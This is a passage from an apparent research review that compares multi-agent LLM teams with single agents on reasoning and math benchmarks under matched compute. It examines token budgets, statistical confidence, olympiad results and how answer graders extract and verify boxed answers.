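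1. Messages are a function of the full context, M = g(C), possibly with some randomness. Anyone who already knows C learns nothing more about Y from M.

2. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, says that processing data cannot add information about something else. Hence

   I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

   where the mutual information I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

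3. Put in terms of the uncertainty H that remains about the answer, this becomes

   H(Y | M) ≥ H(Y | C).

4. Let Pₑ(X) be the lowest error rate that any rule can reach if it reads only X. Take any rule for answering from M. Someone who has C can generate the same message from it, apply the same rule and make exactly the same errors. The best rule for C is therefore at least as good:

   Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

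In the chest problem, C might be the full working, with 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and M the message "560". A reader with the full working could always reduce it to that message, and so can do at least as well as a reader with only the message.

The proof is correct, but it concerns an ideal reader who makes the best possible use of whatever it reads. This makes the result mostly uninformative for mathematics. The statement of the chest problem already fixes the answer at 595, so an ideal reader has no uncertainty left before anyone writes any reasoning. The same is true of every team member who sees the problem. Both sides of the inequality in step 3 are then zero, so it favours neither a single model nor a team. Models get mathematics problems wrong because deriving the answer takes work, which the theorem does not measure.

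The theorem also compares a text with a summary of that same text, but in the experiment the single agent and the team write different texts. Two attempts of 500 tokens are not a summary of one attempt of 1,000, so the proof does not show which is better.

Wunderlich and colleagues found that real models can fall far short of ideal readers. On their questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3% alone but 52.9% when it had to combine answers written by the much smaller 8B version. An ideal reader would have ignored the weak answers and still scored 64.3%.

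Tran and Kiela allow for part of this. A model that uses its context badly is in effect working from a degraded version, C̃. The theorem still guarantees that M holds no more information than C, but M may hold more than C̃. They therefore predict that teams will catch up when a single agent loses track of its own context. *PACE* (2026) similarly states that the bound requires a fixed total of reasoning tokens and a single agent whose reasoning does not get worse over longer contexts, and that teams can get around it when a task calls for external tools or separate contexts.

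To test the prediction, Tran and Kiela damaged the model's reasoning before it wrote its answer. They ran Qwen on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens and, in one version, replaced a share of the reasoning tokens with random ones.

| Share of reasoning replaced | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

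The team overtook the single agent at the heaviest damage, as predicted. Masking 70% of the words had a similar but weaker effect, where the team scored 23.1% and the single agent 22.0%. When Tran and Kiela deleted words or inserted irrelevant sentences, the single agent was still ahead at the highest level of damage.

This support is limited because the single agent and the team were not damaged equally. The damage affected the reasoning text but not the messages that the team's workers wrote to each other afterwards. The single agent also lost only six points when random tokens replaced 70% of its reasoning, which suggests that these questions depend more on recall than on written reasoning. The same damage would probably ruin a long mathematical derivation.

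### Requested, reported and visible thinking

Tran and Kiela could cut off the open-weight models' reasoning at exactly the limit. With Gemini they could only request a limit through Google's API, and the requested, reported and visible amounts of reasoning were very different. For Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone on MuSiQue, they requested up to 10,000 thinking tokens. The API reported an average of 1,687, and the reasoning text it returned had 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens.

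Tran and Kiela conclude that the reported count is inflated, in this case by a factor of 4.7. Google's documentation for the interface suggests a simpler explanation. It says that the returned text is only a summary, while the budget and the bill apply to the full reasoning. The reported count is therefore probably the best available measure of the compute used, and the length of the visible text is a poor one.

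Which system used more tokens can depend on how the tokens are counted. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent used more than the sequential team by the reported count (816 against 644) but fewer when counted from the visible text (390 against 693). This may be because the team's several short summaries are together longer than one summary of a longer thought.

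Google also warns that the model may exceed the budget or fall short of it, and gives 128 tokens as the lowest setting for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This undermines the comparison at 100 tokens. Under that nominal limit, the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro used 84 thinking tokens, while the teams used between 219 and 406. The sequential team scored 65.4% on FRAMES, compared with 36.8% for the single agent, but it used more than three times as many thinking tokens.

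The limit of 500 tokens is also too low, since splitting it among four agents gives each 125, which is below the minimum. On MuSiQue, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro used 310 tokens under either limit, as expected if each call fell back to the lowest setting.

Averaging the results separately for the two open-weight models and the two Gemini models shows how much this matters.

| Models | Limit | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
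|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 100 | 26.3% | 28.3% | 28.4% |
| Open-weight | 1,000 | 34.2% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Open-weight | 10,000 | 35.2% | 30.3% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 100 | 31.8% | 44.5% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1,000 | 49.4% | 46.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 10,000 | 50.1% | 47.1% | 51.8% |

With a thinking budget of 100 tokens, debate leads by about 14 points with Gemini but by only two with the open-weight models, which stayed within the limit. Even those two points may partly reflect uncounted text, because the budget excludes answers and a team writes several answers.

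At 10,000 tokens, debate beat the single agent with Gemini but lost by three points with the open-weight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's debates did especially well on MuSiQue, where they beat the standard single agent at every token limit. At the highest limit, however, the debates used 6,615 tokens per question, while the single agent used 1,522.

Part of that lead disappears when the single agent thinks for longer. Tran and Kiela tried a prompt that asks it to consider several interpretations of the question before answering. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue from 41.9% to 45.5%, compared with 47.0% for debate. The longer prompt gave little or no benefit with the open-weight models.

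Newer interfaces give experimenters even less control. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the models' thinking levels as "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees". According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, current Claude models reject a numerical thinking budget. Users can set an effort level, which is only guidance, or a strict limit on thinking and answer combined. Anyone comparing teams and single agents on such models has to record how much each side used, because equal settings do not ensure equal compute.

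### Whether 10,000 tokens is a hard test

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) describe the usual case for teams, which is that models do worse as problems and contexts grow, and a team can split a long task into shorter ones. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, has objected that 10,000 tokens fit easily in one call. If so, the experiment never reaches the point where dividing the work should help.

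The token counts support Arora. Google allows Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 32,768 thinking tokens in a single call, more than three times the largest budget in the study. The standard single agent averaged no more than about 1,700 tokens with any of the four models, so raising the limit from 2,000 to 10,000 hardly changed what it did. The study therefore shows little about tasks that strain a model's context.

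In mathematics, how much the objection matters depends on the benchmark. A grade-school problem needs far fewer than 10,000 tokens, so a test with small token budgets is fair for such problems. On a hard olympiad problem, a reasoning model can write many times that amount, and a single agent might fail to use its earlier work correctly.

### The same computing time

Wunderlich and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model without the built-in long reasoning of the models in the other study. They tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Across 34 configurations, they compared voting, debate, mixture of agents and self-refinement, in which one model criticises and rewrites its own solution. In the main comparison, every team member was a copy of the same model, so differences in ability between models cannot explain the gains.

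The configuration with the smallest compute budget was one chain of thought, a single solution written step by step. The largest budget was about 20 times as big. The table shows the best result for each method in that range.

| Method | Best configuration | Solutions written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | – | 1 | 64.3% |
| Voting | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
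| Mixture of agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Self-refinement scored below a single chain of thought in every configuration, despite costing more.

Debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and mixture of agents beat it by 2.7. The paper presents these as gains at equal compute, but they compare each method's best score anywhere in the range. Mixture of agents got its best score with 16 solutions and voting with only 10. Giving voting more samples would probably not have closed the gap, though, because it had stopped improving at around ten.

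Wunderlich and colleagues compare methods at every compute budget by plotting each configuration's accuracy against its computing time and drawing the Pareto front. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration is at least as accurate in less computing time. The best debate, for example, generates eight solutions and scores 70.0%, so it cannot be on the front, because a mixture with three models and two layers scores 70.1% with only four.

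Mixtures of agents make up most of the front. They did best with one more model than layers, as in both mixtures mentioned here. The small mixture gains 5.8 points over a single chain, and the largest gains 7.1. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets up to three times that of a single chain, which are too small for a useful mixture.

Debate improved with more agents, up to four, but not reliably with more rounds. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore criticize the earlier test by Huang and colleagues for trying only three agents. But Wunderlich and colleagues found only a small lead for debate, and Ferreira and colleagues found no lead on average when they compared debate with nine votes.

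### How computing time counts reading and writing

The cost in this study is an estimate of the time needed on eight A100 graphics processors. For a model with P parameters, each token takes about 2P arithmetic operations, whether the model reads it or writes it. The processors must also fetch the model's weights from memory, once for a whole prompt but again for every token they write. Arithmetic and fetching happen at the same time, so the slower one determines the duration:

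time = max(arithmetic, fetching) for reading + max(arithmetic, fetching) for writing.

The study assumes that the processors handle 16 requests together and share the fetching among them. By its figures for the 70B model, reading a token takes about 14 microseconds and writing one takes about 176, or about 12.5 times as long. A team can therefore read its members' work fairly quickly.

Suppose four agents debate a problem by each writing a 500-token solution, reading all four solutions and writing another 500 tokens. Together they write 4,000 tokens and read 8,000, not counting the problem itself. A vote over eight 500-token solutions uses the same number of written tokens, but the debate takes about 1.16 times as much computing time and uses three times as many tokens in total.

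These times are theoretical, and real systems may differ. The formula also leaves out the time processors spend rereading the stored context for each new token, so it underestimates how long teams take with their long prompts.

### How certain the gains are

For an accuracy p measured on n questions, Wunderlich and colleagues calculate the 95% confidence interval as

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Voting scored 68.7%, so its true accuracy could be between 65.8% and 71.6%. That range overlaps widely with the mixture's, which runs from 68.6% to 74.2% around a score of 71.4%.

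Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, because both methods appear to have answered the same questions, so an easy or hard sample affects both. Significance depends on how many questions only one method got right. The mixture's lead of 27 questions would be statistically significant if there were fewer than about 190 such questions among the 1,000. Debate's lead of 13 would need fewer than about 45. The paper gives intervals only for the separate scores, so the mixture's lead may or may not be significant, and debate's probably is not.

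Choosing the best configuration after seeing the scores also favours the multi-agent methods, since debate and mixture of agents each have two settings to vary, while voting has only one, the number of samples. It would be fairer to choose each method's configuration on one set of questions and compare the methods on another.

Wunderlich and colleagues answer that the pattern holds across similar configurations, on BBH (another set of reasoning tasks), and with the 8B model. In each of those repeats, two of the three mixtures that followed their rule of one more model than layers were on the Pareto front. This makes luck alone a less likely explanation for the mixture-of-agents result, but it doesn't establish the size of the gain.

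They also report that extra compute helps most on difficult questions. On questions that a single chain answered correctly less than a quarter of the time, using 15 to 20 times as much compute raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4%. On easy questions, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6%. These figures average over all the methods, so they show the benefit of extra compute, not of exchange between agents.

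### What could explain the disagreement

The tasks differ in how easily a team can find a correct answer but fail to report it. Tran and Kiela asked for free-form answers, and their sequential team sometimes made this mistake. Wunderlich and colleagues had the model choose among the printed options at the end of every method, which makes the mistake less likely. Their agents also read full solutions, while Tran and Kiela's debaters saw only answers. Mathematics problems usually need free-form answers, as in Tran and Kiela's study, but a full solution gives the other agents something to check, as in the study by Wunderlich and colleagues.

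The budgets work in different ways too. Tran and Kiela divided a fixed allowance, so four agents sharing 1,000 tokens had 250 each, while Qwen alone used about 900. Wunderlich and colleagues let every agent write a full solution and measured the compute afterwards. If teams do worse because their agents are cut short, they should recover as the limit rises. In Tran and Kiela's results, the roles, debate and ensemble teams did recover, but by then they were using far more tokens than the single agent.

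The choice of model may matter more than either. A reasoning model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again within one call, so it may already do much of what a team would add. Llama 3.1 mostly writes one solution and stops, which leaves more for other agents to correct. Wunderlich and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for reasoning models.

The unit used to measure the budget probably explains less of the difference in results. Reading takes little computing time, so counting total tokens instead would make the teams' budgets look much larger. But voting had levelled off in Wunderlich and colleagues' test, so more samples would not have helped it much. In Tran and Kiela's test, counting the tokens that agents read would only have strengthened the case for the single agent.

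The two studies also compared teams with different baselines. Tran and Kiela used one long attempt by a reasoning model and did not test voting. Wunderlich and colleagues used a vote over short attempts by a model without built-in reasoning, and did not test a long attempt by a reasoning model. Both results could be right, because a mixture of agents could beat the vote and still lose to the long attempt.

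## Hard problems, where teams report their largest gains

Olympiad problems leave more room for improvement than most of the problem sets in the tests above, and teams report their largest gains on them. Yang and colleagues, based mainly at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, provide the most detailed evidence. They ran four procedures on the same 4,181 problems from Omni-MATH 2, a sample large enough that chance should move each overall score by less than two points. Every agent was a copy of gpt-oss-120b at temperature zero.

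- One-shot: the model solves the problem once and submits its answer.
- Retries: if the grader rejects the answer, the same model tries again, up to three attempts in all. It sees its last answer, a short record of its failures and a hint.
- Pipeline: a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. This team also gets up to three attempts, with two rounds of review in each.
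- Discussion: three peers state how confident they are and may propose answers, and this poll decides who speaks next. Once there is a candidate answer, all three must approve it before the team submits it. They too get up to three attempts.

| Procedure | Final pass rate | First-attempt pass rate | Tokens per problem | Grader calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
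| Retries | 78.8% | 57.4% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 85.2% | 72.8% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Discussion | 89.2% | 78.6% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

Discussion finished 10.4 points ahead of the single agent with retries. On first attempts it led by 21.2 points, so the team's advantage came from solving more problems before any grader had seen an answer. After one failure, the team and the single agent were about equally likely to succeed on the second attempt (37.2% and 37.0%), although the problems the team had failed were probably harder.

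Discussion also beat the pipeline, even though the pipeline had the more reliable reviewer. When that reviewer objected to an answer, the answer was wrong 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for peers in the discussion. But a valid objection changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. Requiring the executor to acknowledge each objection lowered the pipeline's final score to 82.5%, while putting the objections directly into the executor's working context raised the score to 86.3%.

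### The gain by difficulty

Omni-MATH's ten difficulty tiers come mostly from human ratings, so they do not depend on which problems this model found hard. The table shows final pass rates.

| Tier | Problems | One-shot | Retries | Pipeline | Discussion | Discussion minus retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 93% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 517 | 87% | 93% | 95% | 95% | +2 |
| 3 | 20 | 60% | 80% | 85% | 85% | +5 |
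| 4 | 1,106 | 70% | 86% | 88% | 93% | +7 |
| 5 | 1,078 | 56% | 78% | 83% | 89% | +11 |
| 6 | 497 | 38% | 69% | 79% | 83% | +14 |
| 7 | 358 | 29% | 61% | 77% | 81% | +20 |
| 8 | 328 | 30% | 69% | 84% | 87% | +18 |
| 9 | 146 | 21% | 66% | 82% | 84% | +18 |
| 10 | 15 | 20% | 53% | 73% | 93% | +40 |

Tiers 3 and 10 have too few problems for us to conclude much. Elsewhere, the two teams add at most about two points on the easiest tiers and between 10 and 20 points on tiers 6 to 9.

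Most of this growth occurs because the single agent leaves more problems unsolved on harder tiers. At every tier from 4 to 9, discussion roughly halved the number of unsolved problems. The single agent left 14% unsolved on tier 4 and 39% on tier 7, so halving those shares gives gains of seven and about 20 percentage points.

*PACE* recommends comparing gains across difficulty levels on a scale that allows for this, such as the odds ratio,

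[p_team / (1 − p_team)] ÷ [p_single / (1 − p_single)],

where p is the share of problems solved. For discussion against retries, it is about 2 on tier 4 and between 2.2 and 2.9 on tiers 5 to 9. By this measure the team's advantage still grows with difficulty, but only mildly.

The same pattern appears when a single agent retries. On tier 9, retrying raised its score by 45 points, from 21% to 66%, more than twice what discussion then added.

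### What "matched" leaves out

Yang and colleagues call the single agent with retries their matched baseline. It has the same model, grader and limit of three attempts as the teams, but not the same compute. Discussion used about 13 times as many tokens as the baseline, and the pipeline used about eight times as many. Each additional problem that discussion solved compared with the retrying agent took about 5.5 million tokens.

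It is not quite clear whether these tokens include text that the agents read. The results table labels them generated tokens, but the paper defines the same quantity as average total tokens, which would normally include that text. The difference matters because the agents reread a growing discussion.

The final pass rates also depend on help that a model would not have in a contest. The grader has the reference answer, and after a rejection another model call generates a hint that must not reveal it. The rejection alone can help, because on a problem with two plausible answers it leaves only one. The retrying agent and both teams all receive this help, so it does not explain the whole gap between them. But 89.2% is the accuracy of three peers with this help, not on their own.

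The first-attempt scores avoid the problem of grader feedback, at least for discussion, and the number of grader calls supports this. If the grader is called only at the end of each attempt, every problem needs one call, a second if the first attempt fails and a third if the second also fails. For discussion this gives 1 + 0.214 + 0.134 = 1.35 calls per problem, which matches the reported figure, and the retrying agent's 1.69 fits as well. The pipeline should have needed 1.46 calls per problem but made 2.19, so it may have consulted the grader within attempts. If it did, its first-attempt score of 72.8% also benefited from feedback.

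Discussion's first-attempt lead of 21.2 points is therefore real, but it compares one solution with a long exchange among three agents. Yang and colleagues note that these scores are not compute-matched. The comparison also lacks a control that takes a vote among many single-model solutions. With the tokens that discussion used per problem, the model could have written about 33 one-shot solutions and submitted the most common answer. If half of the team's tokens were read rather than written, and the model reads about 12 times as fast as it writes, which is Wunderlich and colleagues' estimate for another model, equal computing time would still allow about 18 solutions. Matching only the first attempt would allow somewhat fewer, because the team's total includes its retries.

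Nobody can infer the result of that vote from the published scores. Voting could close much of the gap, as it did on easier problems, but it could fail on the hardest tiers. If a model solves 21% of tier 9 in one attempt, its most common answer to a problem there may often be wrong. The experiment would need a temperature above zero.

Much of the lead seems to come from having several attempts to choose from. When the three peers reviewed candidate answers for approval, they corrected 25.7% of the wrong ones and made 6.5% of the right ones wrong. Over all attempts, this raised the share of correct answers by 6.7 points, only about a third of the first-attempt lead. The rest probably arose earlier, while the peers were proposing answers and the protocol was choosing among them. A vote also chooses among several answers, but here the peers had read one another's messages by then.

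The ranking also depends on the model. With Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B, on a sample of 835 problems, discussion solved 58.7% and the single agent with retries solved 60.5%. On first attempts, discussion scored 38.3% and the single agent scored 42.5%, even though discussion made 130 model calls per problem and the single agent made seven. The pipeline had the best final score, 65.6%, but on first attempts it was less than a percentage point ahead of the single agent.

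### Whether difficulty predicts the benefit

Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, tested whether more elaborate procedures help more on harder problems. For mathematics, they used 200 problems from the AMC, the American contests that qualify students for AIME, and estimated difficulty from human results. They ran five open-weight models on these problems with each of five methods. The token counts below count each written token as four read tokens, to reflect typical prices.

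| Method | Accuracy | Weighted tokens (plain call = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single call | 89.3% | 1.0 |
| Single call with a step-by-step prompt | 87.9% | 1.2 |
| Self-refinement | 89.8% | 2.1 |
| Three solutions, then a call that selects one | 90.5% | 3.8 |
| Debate between two agents, with a judge | 89.1% | 3.6 |

The best method scored 1.2 points higher than a plain call but used almost four times as many tokens, and debate produced no gain. Self-refinement and selection did significantly better than the step-by-step prompt, but that prompt did worse on average than a plain call.

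Accuracy fell from 99% on the easiest tenth of the problems to 52% on the hardest, which left much more room for improvement on hard problems. Leins and colleagues found no sign that the multi-call methods became relatively more useful there (p = 0.87). Their statistical model uses odds, so gains in percentage points could still be larger on hard problems. The largest gain in any difficulty quarter of the AMC problems was 5.2 points, from selection in the hardest quarter. This is broadly compatible with the Omni-MATH results, where the team's advantage changed much less in odds than in percentage points.

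The choice of model mattered more than problem difficulty. Compared with the step-by-step prompt, debate raised Gemma 4's accuracy by 11 points and lowered GLM 4.7 Flash's by 9.5. But Gemma's accuracy was nine points lower with the step-by-step prompt than with the plain one. Compared with a plain call, debate raised it only two points, from 90.5% to 92.5%, and used about five times as many weighted tokens per correct answer. A study that tested only Gemma, and only against the step-by-step prompt, could have reported an 11-point gain from debate.

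Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, looked for a general rule for when teams help. They compared five ways of organising agents in 260 configurations across six benchmarks and three model families, holding prompts, tools and compute budgets constant. A single agent's accuracy was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help, and when that accuracy was above roughly 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. One of the four team designs uses independent agents, which would count as a single-model baseline in this report.

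The threshold comes from a regression, which *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) sets out. With single-agent accuracy b measured in standard deviations above its average, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 b.

It reaches zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 45%. However, the interaction term, −0.236, is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among configurations from the same group. An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), reports that the main effect of single-agent accuracy remains significant after this correction. The evidence that teams tend to help less when the single agent is strong is therefore firmer than the evidence for a boundary at 45%.

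Kim and colleagues offer the threshold as a practical rule, and it was right in 15 of 16 validation cases. Those cases came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which test software and command-line work, so applying the rule to mathematics is riskier. *PACE* points out that high and low baseline scores tend to come from different benchmarks, so an apparent effect of accuracy may be an effect of the task. Chance can also make weak baselines look more improvable than they are, because a gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, and bad luck that lowers the single agent's score raises the gain.

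The Omni-MATH results do not fit the 45% rule neatly. The model solved 70% of tier 4 and 56% of tier 5 in one attempt, yet discussion scored 7 and 11 points higher than the retrying agent on those tiers. These results do not refute the rule, because it concerns teams with no more compute than the single agent.

### Problems that reveal partial progress

Communication between agents has produced much larger gains outside benchmark mathematics. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. Identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared a log of findings and failures but had no fixed roles. The researchers chose this model because it still had room to improve, whereas newer models solve the games easily.

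| Agents | Games solved, independent agents | Games solved, communicating team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

For independent agents, a game counts as solved if any one of them finishes it. By this measure, a team did as well as at least four times as many independent agents. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but they would still have an advantage with the same token budget, because matching their results with more independent agents would have taken 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams used.

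The team's lead rests on few games, though. The team of five finished only four of the 25 games even once, and two of those four account for most of the lead. No single agent finished one of those two in 64 runs, while the team finished it in 65% of its runs.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task needs m discoveries in sequence, and agent i would take a time Xᵢⱼ to make discovery j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has made all the discoveries, while a team that shares each discovery needs only the fastest agent at each stage:

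T_independent = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ,  T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ.

If one agent needs one hour for the first discovery and nine for the second, and another needs eight and two, each needs ten hours alone. Together they need three, because each makes the discovery it is faster at. When m = 1, the two formulas are identical and communication saves no time.

The model assumes that agents can tell when they have made progress. In ARC-AGI-3, they know because they reach the next level. Park and colleagues also found gains on two optimisation tasks, packing shapes into a rectangle and shrinking an image classifier, where the agents could check their score repeatedly. A contest problem usually gives no such signal before the final answer. A proved lemma could serve as a shared discovery, but the agents have to judge for themselves whether the proof is right.

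Independent attempts did as well or better under two conditions, one of which was a small budget. With less than about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better because the teams first had to put effort into coordination. Park and colleagues also divided one agent's allowance of moves among five communicating agents in two games where teams otherwise did well, and the team then did worse than the single agent.

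The other condition was poor feedback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agents often could not tell a good partial solution from a bad one using their own checks. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the 89 tasks, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%, a difference of only one or two tasks. This comparison slightly favours the independent agents, since it credits them with the better of two results while the team has to submit one.

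### A team win on competition problems at a similar budget

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, report that a team of models did better on competition problems than a single model with roughly equal compute. The team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, older models chosen because they had room to improve. It first worked on 15 problems from AIME 2024, and o3-mini used the transcripts to devise better strategies for working together, such as rules for who should speak when and who should check the result. The team then applied up to ten of these strategies to each new problem, and o3-mini chose among the resulting solutions.

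Averaged over five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team scored 66.7%. Its strongest member scored 48.8% in a single normal attempt and 58.7% when it followed the same strategies alone with about the same total compute. So extra compute and better organisation accounted for 9.9 points of the team's 17.9-point gain over a single attempt, leaving 8.0 points attributable to the team.

That eight-point gain includes the benefit of mixing three different models. Even a perfect choice among the three members' separate answers would have scored only 59.0%, so the team found solutions that were missing from those answers. But it also produced several candidate solutions per problem, which gave it more chances to find a correct one. A vote among the same three models with the same total compute would show how much of the gain depends on communication.

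Pappu and colleagues also compared eight benchmarks by how reliably a team can tell correct reasoning from incorrect. The more reliably teams could do this, the more they improved on their strongest member (rank correlation 0.90). This agrees with the results from ARC-AGI-3 and Terminal-Bench, and suggests that the counting model of debate described earlier, in which agents cannot recognise a good argument, fits some tasks much better than others.

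### A record on twelve problems

*STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of three agents built on GPT-5.5. One agent solves the problem in steps, another checks each step, and a third keeps track of failed approaches and can tell the first to start over. The system beat or equalled all the single models it was compared with on eight competition benchmarks. Its largest lead over the strongest model was on MathArena Apex 2025, where it scored 93.75% and GPT-5.5 alone scored 80.21%.

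Apex has only 12 problems, so the lead of 13.5 points is about 1.6 problems. The baseline is the average of separate attempts by GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, without voting or retries. Wu and colleagues took the baseline scores from MathArena where it had published them and otherwise averaged four runs of their own. The team's score is also an average of four runs, but each run can include many model calls. Each solver call alone may take up to 30 minutes, and there is no stated limit on the total. 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *横扫八大数学竞赛* (2026) that the system took about eight minutes on an AIME problem and more than 55 on an Apex problem.

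The published figures give a rough idea of what a vote might have achieved. GPT-5.5's score corresponds to 77 correct answers in 96 runs, eight for each problem. Seven of the 19 errors were on one problem, where the correct answer is 1/2 but the model tended to answer 3/4. A vote would almost certainly have failed there. If the other 12 errors were spread thinly, a vote would have solved the remaining 11 problems and scored 91.7%, almost as much as the team. If they were concentrated on three problems, it might have solved only eight of the 12.

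The problem whose answer is 1/2 provides the best argument for using a team. The team's solver also settled on 3/4 at first and failed three times to complete the proof. The supervising agent then concluded that the claim was false, ruled out that approach and ordered a new plan, which led to the correct answer. More votes would not have corrected the error, although a single model that kept a record of its failures might have.

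Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, using the older GPT-5.2 to save money. By itself, that model scored 13.5% on Apex, and with the full system it scored 52.1%. When the solver could no longer return to an earlier step or start over, the score fell to 16.7%, so nearly all of the gain depended on backtracking. Preventing the solver from arguing with the checker lowered the score by only two points, or one of 48 answers.

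The researchers credit the gains to how the system organises its agents rather than to the particular models, but their results with other models are uneven. With Claude Opus 4.7 in all three roles, the system scored 43.8%, only three points more than that model alone. When Opus replaced GPT-5.5 only as the supervisor, the score dropped from 93.75% to 58.3%, 22 points below GPT-5.5 alone.

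## How boxed answers are graded

A mathematics score counts the answers a grader accepted, so it depends on the grader as well as the system that wrote them. For MATH, AIME and similar benchmarks, the grader is usually a short program that must extract one expression from a response that can be thousands of words long.

### From response to verdict

Most prompts ask for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`. A typical grader then takes six steps, and a correct answer can fail at any of them.

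1. Find the last complete box. Models often box an intermediate result before the final one, so the last box is usually the right choice. It is the wrong choice if a model boxes 595 for the chest problem and then adds a check that ends in `\boxed{140}`. The box must also be complete, because a token limit can cut a response off at `\boxed{59`.

2. Match the braces. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, a search that stops at the first closing brace returns `\frac{1`. The program has to count opening and closing braces until they balance.

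3. If there is no box, fall back on another pattern. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical-physics calculations, tries an answer line, then the last equation, then the last number. For AIME and GSM8K, *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) takes the last number in the final 160 characters. From a response ending "so there are 595 gems of 3 kinds", that rule would return 3.

4. Normalise the notation. The program replaces `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction, with `\frac`, and removes dollar signs and commands that only resize brackets. Such lists of rules are never complete. Without a rule for redundant brackets, (1/2) and 1/2 remain different answers.

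5. Parse the text into a symbolic expression that algebra software can handle. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes an older parser that reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. It returned nothing at all for 100%, for a matrix or for a union of two intervals.

6. Compare the result with the reference. A comparison of text rejects 2√2 when the reference is √8. Algebra software accepts it, because it can check whether the difference between two expressions is zero. It still needs a rule for rounding, since 0.333333 is not exactly 1/3.

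The last step can also accept answers that should be marked wrong. If a problem asks for the expansion of (x − 1)², a purely symbolic check accepts (x − 1)², which only repeats the question.

Rounding rules can let wrong answers through as well. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that accepts an answer x for a reference r if

|x − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|.

When x is off by one, the left side is 1, so the condition holds whenever r is at least 10,000. Of the 1,287 off-by-one answers it judged, the checker accepted all 206 for which r was at least 10,000 and rejected the rest. AIME answers are at most 999, so this fault doesn't affect them, but other contest problems, such as those that count arrangements, can have much larger answers.

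### Three scores for the same responses

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a blog post from May 2026, shows how much these steps can matter. It compares three graders on the same sampled responses, eight from Qwen3-8B and eight from Qwen3-14B for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| Grader | Where it finds the answer | How it compares | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
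| A | a line "Answer: …" near the end | text, after normalising | 18.55% | 35.05% |
| B | the same line, otherwise a box | text, after normalising | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| C | Math-Verify's default search | algebra software | 96.35% | 94.53% |

The prompt required a final line beginning "Answer:", but the models had been trained to box answers. Many responses gave the answer only in a box, which grader A ignores. Graders A and B differ only in how they extract answers, so extraction accounts for the entire first increase of 59.6 points, or 2,384 of the 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B.

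The cause of the second jump, of 18.2 points, is less clear. The post attributes it to the equivalence check and lists answers that only grader C accepted, such as 0.5 for 1/2 and ½(p − q) for (p − q)/2. However, grader C also uses a different extractor, which may have contributed to the jump.

The AIME results help separate the effect of C's extractor from that of its equivalence check. AIME answers are whole numbers, so algebra software rarely needs to match different forms of the same answer. Switching from B to C raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 2.5 points on the 2024 problems and 1.25 on the 2025 problems. Most of the 18.2-point gain on MATH-500 therefore probably comes from the equivalence check. Testing a fourth grader with C's extractor and B's text comparison would settle this.

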